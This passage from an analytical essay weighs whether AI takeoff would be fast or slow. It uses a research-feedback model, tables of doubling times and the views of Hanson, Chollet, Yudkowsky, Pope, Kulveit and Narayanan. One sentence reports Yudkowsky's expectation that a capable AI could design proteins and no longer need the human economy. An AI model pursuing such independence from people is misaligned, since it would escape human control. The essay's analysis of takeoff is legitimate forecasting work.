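But two equally general AIs could have different values of λ. One might test its ideas with small experiments that need little computing, so doubling its effort would double its progress, and λ would be 1. The other might have to train a huge network to test each idea, so its copies would spend most of their time waiting for the same computers, and λ would be 0.5. With β at 0.7, each doubling would raise the first AI's growth rate by 23 percent and lower the second's by 13 percent.

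Generality does not determine β either. A simple mechanism might even raise β, because a design built on a few ideas may leave little to improve once researchers have found them. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made this point in 2008, expecting the program behind a working AI to be short and already well optimised, with most of the mind in a vast network of learned connections that the AI could not easily redesign. Transformers fit that description well. On the other hand, Byrnes lists many ways to improve on a human brain without a new basic design, including more neurons, greater speed and copies that share what they learn. The list shows that there is room for improvement, but not how quickly improvements become harder to make.

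Step 6 therefore needs a premise that the first five steps don't provide. It could be that λ exceeds β and improvement is already quick when AI takes over the research, or that the first working version of the mechanism is far ahead of everything before it, as Byrnes expects. People's ability to learn algebra, the violin and Python isn't evidence for either, because λ, β and the starting speed depend on how AI research works.

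## Whether dependence on accumulated content means a slow takeoff

If people can do algebra and program mainly because of what earlier generations worked out, an AI needs a large stock of content as well as a good learning mechanism. Supporters of the cultural-content reply often conclude that AI will advance gradually, but they must also assume that an AI would be slow to get the content.

### Many small tools

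Hanson's case for gradual progress starts from his claim, in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, that most of the value in industry, schools and companies comes from many specialised tools, and little from the few most general ones. If intelligence is also a collection of such tools, most improvements to it will be small. For example, a system that divides its working time equally among 20 modules saves only 2.5 percent of that time when one module becomes twice as fast.

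He supported this with records of past innovation. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was on trend for the computing power it used, although it looked like a jump on a chart of Go programs by date. The most-cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and he said the pattern is the same in every field.

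The evidence from citations is weak. If the pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, it may reflect how academics cite each other more than how much each idea contributed.

Hanson also argues that the cortex's uniform appearance doesn't show that the mind is simple. In a program of 100,000 lines, 100 lines might account for 90 percent of the running time. A brain runs its parts in parallel, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90 percent of its volume. Neuroscientists could understand that 90 percent and still know little about how the whole system works. Cannell and Byrnes need to answer this argument, although it shows only that the remaining tenth could be complicated.

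He described an experiment that could change his mind. Researchers would build AI systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measure how much the architecture mattered. An architecture that improved performance by 10 percent would hardly affect the speed of a takeoff, but one that improved it a hundredfold could let one team suddenly overtake all the others.

Hanson's remaining argument is about competition. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, he pointed out that Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Early humans gained a decisive advantage over other species, which could neither copy their innovations nor trade with them. When farming and industry arose, other groups copied the innovators or traded with them, so the innovators gained a smaller advantage. Hanson thinks one AI could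 pull far ahead of everyone only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any field.

That argument is about locality, and it gives little reason to expect slow growth, since copying and trade can spread a rapid improvement to everybody. In 2019 he also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems solve research-level mathematics problems.

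### Intelligence outside the brain

In his 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply for MIRI, Chollet says most human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", and he mentions books, computers, mathematics and science. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.

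He concludes that civilisation may eventually create an AI more intelligent than any one person, but that such an AI could not build its successor on its own, just as no one person could build an AI. It would only contribute to a process that already improves itself. He thinks this process has been steady because researchers need longer training as knowledge grows, and each of them covers a narrower field.

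Yudkowsky replied that children have always grown up around other people, so brain development could evolve to depend on their company. The visual cortex also needs light during childhood to develop properly, but nobody infers that it isn't designed for seeing. He then asked why needing tools would slow an AI that had them built in and could use them at full speed.

Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, since speech connects them slowly. The game is weaker evidence against Chollet's main claim, because Kasparov had himself learned from a century and a half of chess literature.

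Chollet's comparison between one AI and one person is the weakest part of his argument. A company that has trained an AI can run a great many copies of it, so even if only a civilisation can build an AI, a single project might have enough workers to count as a civilisation.

### What changed when culture began

In *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to explain why humans took off and why AI need not do the same. Some AI safety researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable in many fields at once, and they often cite human evolution as a precedent.

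In Pope's explanation, almost everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and evolution changes the species only slightly in each generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. If culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. On this account, human brains had been improving steadily, and progress sped up when what people learned began to survive their deaths.

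AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would add little.

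Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems quickly gather their own data, for instance in biology. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human takeoff and to improve fewer abilities at once, since an AI would still need new data for each new field.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope gets the biology wrong. Animals pass on a good deal by means other than genes. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In some areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit considers these neurons a powerful channel for imitation. If animals had such channels long before humans existed, it seems odd that evolution left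 so large a benefit unused.

He suggests that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search for useful ideas that ran on many brains at once and much faster than genetic evolution. To show how sudden this could have been, he imagines a world where our ancestors can cast a spell that makes them 50 percent fitter by repeating a particular string of 128 bits. They could have had more than enough capacity to pass the string on for a million years before anyone happened to find it.

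One commenter answered that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit agreed that language may have been crucial, but said language is the kind of innovation that could arrive suddenly.

Kulveit's examples show that Pope exaggerates how completely other animals lose what they learn, and the experiments with bees, chimpanzees and pigeons support this. The monkey neurons are less convincing, because macaques have them and are still poor imitators. But Kulveit's objection doesn't make human evolution good evidence for a sudden takeoff either. He says the cause is unknown and is sceptical of anyone who draws strong conclusions from it.

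In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding defends a version of Pope's conclusion that doesn't depend on how animals learn. He argues that going from no science to some science, or from no accumulating technology to some, is a step from zero to one that a species can take only once. Later gains extend something that already exists. But other steps of this kind may remain. For example, AI developers can copy a trained mind as often as they like, which has never been possible with human minds.

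### Content can be copied

Every person starts learning from the beginning, and about two decades of childhood and schooling cover only a small part of what humanity knows. An AI can take in much of the written record during one training run. The text used to train Llama 3.1 would take a person about 250,000 years to read, at 250 words a minute for eight hours every day. Copying the trained model also copies everything it learned.

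In Henrich's model of cultural evolution, α is how far a learner usually falls short of the person copied, and β is how widely the results vary. Copying a file loses nothing, so α is zero. If N copies of an AI each try out a variation and all of them then adopt the best one, the expected gain per round is

β(0.577 + ln N)

The gain in each round is 7.5β with a thousand copies and 14.4β with a million, so having a thousand times as many copies doesn't quite double it. But a round could take hours, whereas a human generation takes decades.

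So an intelligence could owe nearly everything to culture and still take off quickly. Hanson came close to accepting this in 2016. Open Philanthropy records his view that a large enough community of AIs that differed and communicated with each other might advance faster through something like cultural evolution. He added that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily without this happening. His point has less force now, because the computers he had in mind couldn't learn from the textbooks they stored.

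Current systems are still bad at retaining what they learn in use. Kulveit's example was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user could explain something new to it, open another conversation and find that it had learned nothing. Developers can give a model notes to reread, but they have to train it again to make lasting changes to its connection strengths. A person learns less from each book than a model does, but keeps learning all day.

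### Content that has to come from the world

Copying can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides published by the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this takes time. A self-driving car or an AI travel agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be exposed to those failures.

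The time needed to gain new knowledge depends on the subject. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) notes that an AI can write, run and correct a program thousands of times without physical experiments, while testing drugs and computer chips requires physical processes. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many copies of an AI help to plan it.

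A discovery from the 1980s involved both kinds of content. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described blood problems that those effects might relieve in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. In 1986 he proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read everything might find many such connections in a day, but doctors would still have to run the trials.

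An AI could also reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to design proteins that do whatever it wants, after which it would no longer need most of the human economy. Nobody knows how far reasoning can replace testing in biology, and that question matters more to the speed of a takeoff than whether human intelligence came from culture.

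Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed theory of why the world responds slowly to AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and divides AI's progress into four stages. New methods come first, then useful products, then early adoption, and finally the reorganisation of companies, laws and habits around the technology. Narayanan illustrated the last stage in his keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Factory owners gained little when they replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years.

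In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities continue to grow rapidly. Their forecast is therefore mostly about AI's effects, whereas a takeoff is a change in what AI can do. AI could go from human ability to far beyond it within months while hospitals and courts took decades to adapt. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, since people can decide how much to let AI do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

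On ability itself, Narayanan and Kapoor think that what people can do depends far more on learning and tools than on biology, and that for many tasks trained people with simple tools are already close to the best possible. They predicted that AI would not do much better than such people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that human brains evolved without any pressure to forecast well, so they are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters. Bensinger makes the same argument about science.

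Being close to the best possible performance may not protect people. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess program would be rated only about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, while a beginner is about 2,500 points below it. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores about 1.5 percent against them, so Carlsen would lose almost every game to the program.

### When AI does only part of the research

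The feedback model can include content that AI can't produce by itself. In its earlier form, AI did all the research, so research effort R was proportional to the level of the software, A. Now suppose that research also needs a fixed input F, such as laboratory experiments or people's judgement:

R = A^a × F^(1−a)

The number a is AI's share of the research input, and doubling A multiplies research effort by 2^a. Since F never changes, it affects only the starting speed. With suitable units,

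growth rate of A = A^(aλ−β)

If AI's share of the research (a) is one half, λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the exponent is −0.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, so improvement slows down. If AI did all the research, with the same λ and β, improvement would speed up. The threshold is a = β/λ, which is 0.7 here. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

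| AI's share of the research input (a) | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | × 1.23 | 4.7 years | 8 weeks |
| 0.9 | × 1.15 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 0.7 | × 1.00 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.5 | × 0.87 | 20 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.2 | × 0.71 | 75 years | 23 years |

AI's share will probably rise as AI takes over more kinds of research, and growth could slow for years and then accelerate once the share passes 0.7. However, the formula overstates AI's effect because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If every new drug needs a ten-year trial, more thinking can't shorten the trial.

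A takeoff can be fast even if growth slows throughout. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might become only 50 times as fast, because they would have to wait for their computers. Since 1,000^0.57 is about 50, his guess implies that aλ is 0.57. With β at 0.7, each doubling would then lower the growth rate by about 9 percent. But a doubling that used to take a year would take about a week at first, and ten doublings would take about four months.

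### Measurements so far

AI companies have started measuring how much their models speed up their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025.

The eightfold rise does not give the value of a, which describes how much total research effort rises when the AI improves. An AI could write most of the code while progress still depended on a few decisions by people or on the supply of computers.

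Nor does faster coding speed up a whole project by the same amount. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that AI has not shortened the rest, such as finding out what customers need and checking what goes out. Suppose Anthropic's engineers now do that third eight times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes

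1 / (2/3 + 1/(3 × 8)) = 1.41

times as fast. Even instant coding would speed it up by only half. A third is a rough estimate, however, and AI may also take over the other two thirds, in which case this limit disappears.

AI systems also have to be reliable before they can work without supervision. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies released over about two years. According to AI as Normal Technology, the models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes succeeding at the same task every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

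The team is also testing how well AI does research. In one experiment, AI agents get a few thousand dollars and a question from a paper that researchers have written but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer but the researchers can judge the one they give. The team had not published detailed findings when Narayanan gave his lecture in July 2026. He expects AI to keep improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, but he thinks judging which questions and answers are worthwhile will be much harder to automate.

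In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said the AI community was nowhere close to building AI that improves itself. By July 2026, Narayanan thought a company might achieve some form of it in the laboratory. He warned that the term "self-improvement" covers everything from automatically searching for better settings to replacing hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.

### Four combinations

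Steps 4 and 5 of the versatility argument are about the learning mechanism, while the cultural-content reply is about what the mechanism learns. Either could be right without the other, so the four possible combinations each lead to a different forecast. In the table, content is easy to get if an AI can copy it or produce it by computation, and hard to get if it requires experiments, use or feedback from people.

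| | Cheap content | Costly content |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | Fast takeoff, perhaps led by whoever finds the mechanism | Quick rise to the limits of existing knowledge, then progress at the speed of experiments |
| Complex mechanism | Gradual progress across many projects, which may become fast once AI does most of the research | Slow takeoff over decades |

Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect something close to the first combination. AlphaGo Zero is a small-scale example, since a fairly simple program produced all its own content by playing against itself. If AI research works the same way, one project could go far beyond human ability before others copy its method.

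An AI built on a simple mechanism that needed hard-to-acquire content would advance less evenly across fields. It could master everything people have written within one training run and soon go further in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but in medicine it would have to wait for trials. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on how much the AI could do with existing knowledge alone. Swanson's discovery suggests that libraries contain useful knowledge that no one has used yet.

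If the mechanism is complex but content is easy to acquire, no single discovery would matter much, so progress would at first look gradual, as Hanson expects. But computers could test each small improvement quickly, and companies could copy it from each other. If AI came to do more than the critical share of the research, the whole field could accelerate. People who expect gradual progress because the brain is complicated tend to overlook this possibility.

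Only the last combination, a complex mechanism with content that is hard to acquire, clearly predicts decades of slow change. Hanson's emphasis on many small tools supports the claim that the mechanism is complex, and Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on practical experience supports the claim that the content is hard to acquire. Neither argument alone rules out a rapid rise in ability.

New knowledge also takes more time and money to produce in some subjects than in others, so an AI might take off quickly in one and slowly in another. AI research is one of the quicker and cheaper subjects, because researchers can test most ideas on a computer. But large training runs take months, and the chips come from factories that take years to build.
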